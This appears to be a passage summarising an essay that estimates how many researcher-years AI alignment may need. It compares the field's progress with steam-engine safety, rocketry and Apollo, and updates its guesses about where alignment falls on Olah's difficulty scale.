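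Growth in the alignment field would greatly reduce the differences, but the growth required may be unrealistic. To finish an Apollo-sized project in 35 years, the field would have to grow to about 590,000 people, more than Apollo employed at its peak.

The estimated total work for P versus NP is in about the same range as for steam-engine safety, yet Olah placed it above Apollo. The essay's author takes this to mean that the upper part of the scale measures how few people can do the work and how little extra money would help, rather than how much work there is. If alignment is like that, the waits in its row are too short, since most of the 750 people now in the field wouldn't be contributing.

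The essay relies less on total person-years than on comparing how far each field had got after similar amounts of work. By its broader criteria, alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. Steam-engine safety had received 3,600 by around 1870, when engineers had safety valves and most of the thermodynamics they needed. Rocketry had received 3,600 by 1945 and 27,000 by about 1954, when most informed people thought a moon landing was at least decades away.

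The author judges alignment to be more advanced than the second and less advanced than the first, and guesses that it is 10–20% complete. The middle estimate of work so far is 10,000 person-years, so the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. This estimate depends mostly on the author's survey of what alignment researchers have achieved. Someone who thinks those achievements won't carry over to superintelligence would reach a very different total from the same history.

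The lack of a solution so far does little to show where alignment falls on Olah's scale. Suppose someone first gives each of the five labels a 20% chance, and takes "trivial" to mean an average of 100 researcher-years of work, "steam engine" 20,000 and "Apollo" 3.5 million. Suppose also that present work hardly helps if the problem is like P versus NP or impossible. After 3,140 researcher-years without a solution, "trivial" has practically no chance, "steam engine" has 22%, and each of the other three has 26%. After another 3,140 researcher-years without one, "steam engine" would fall only to 20%.
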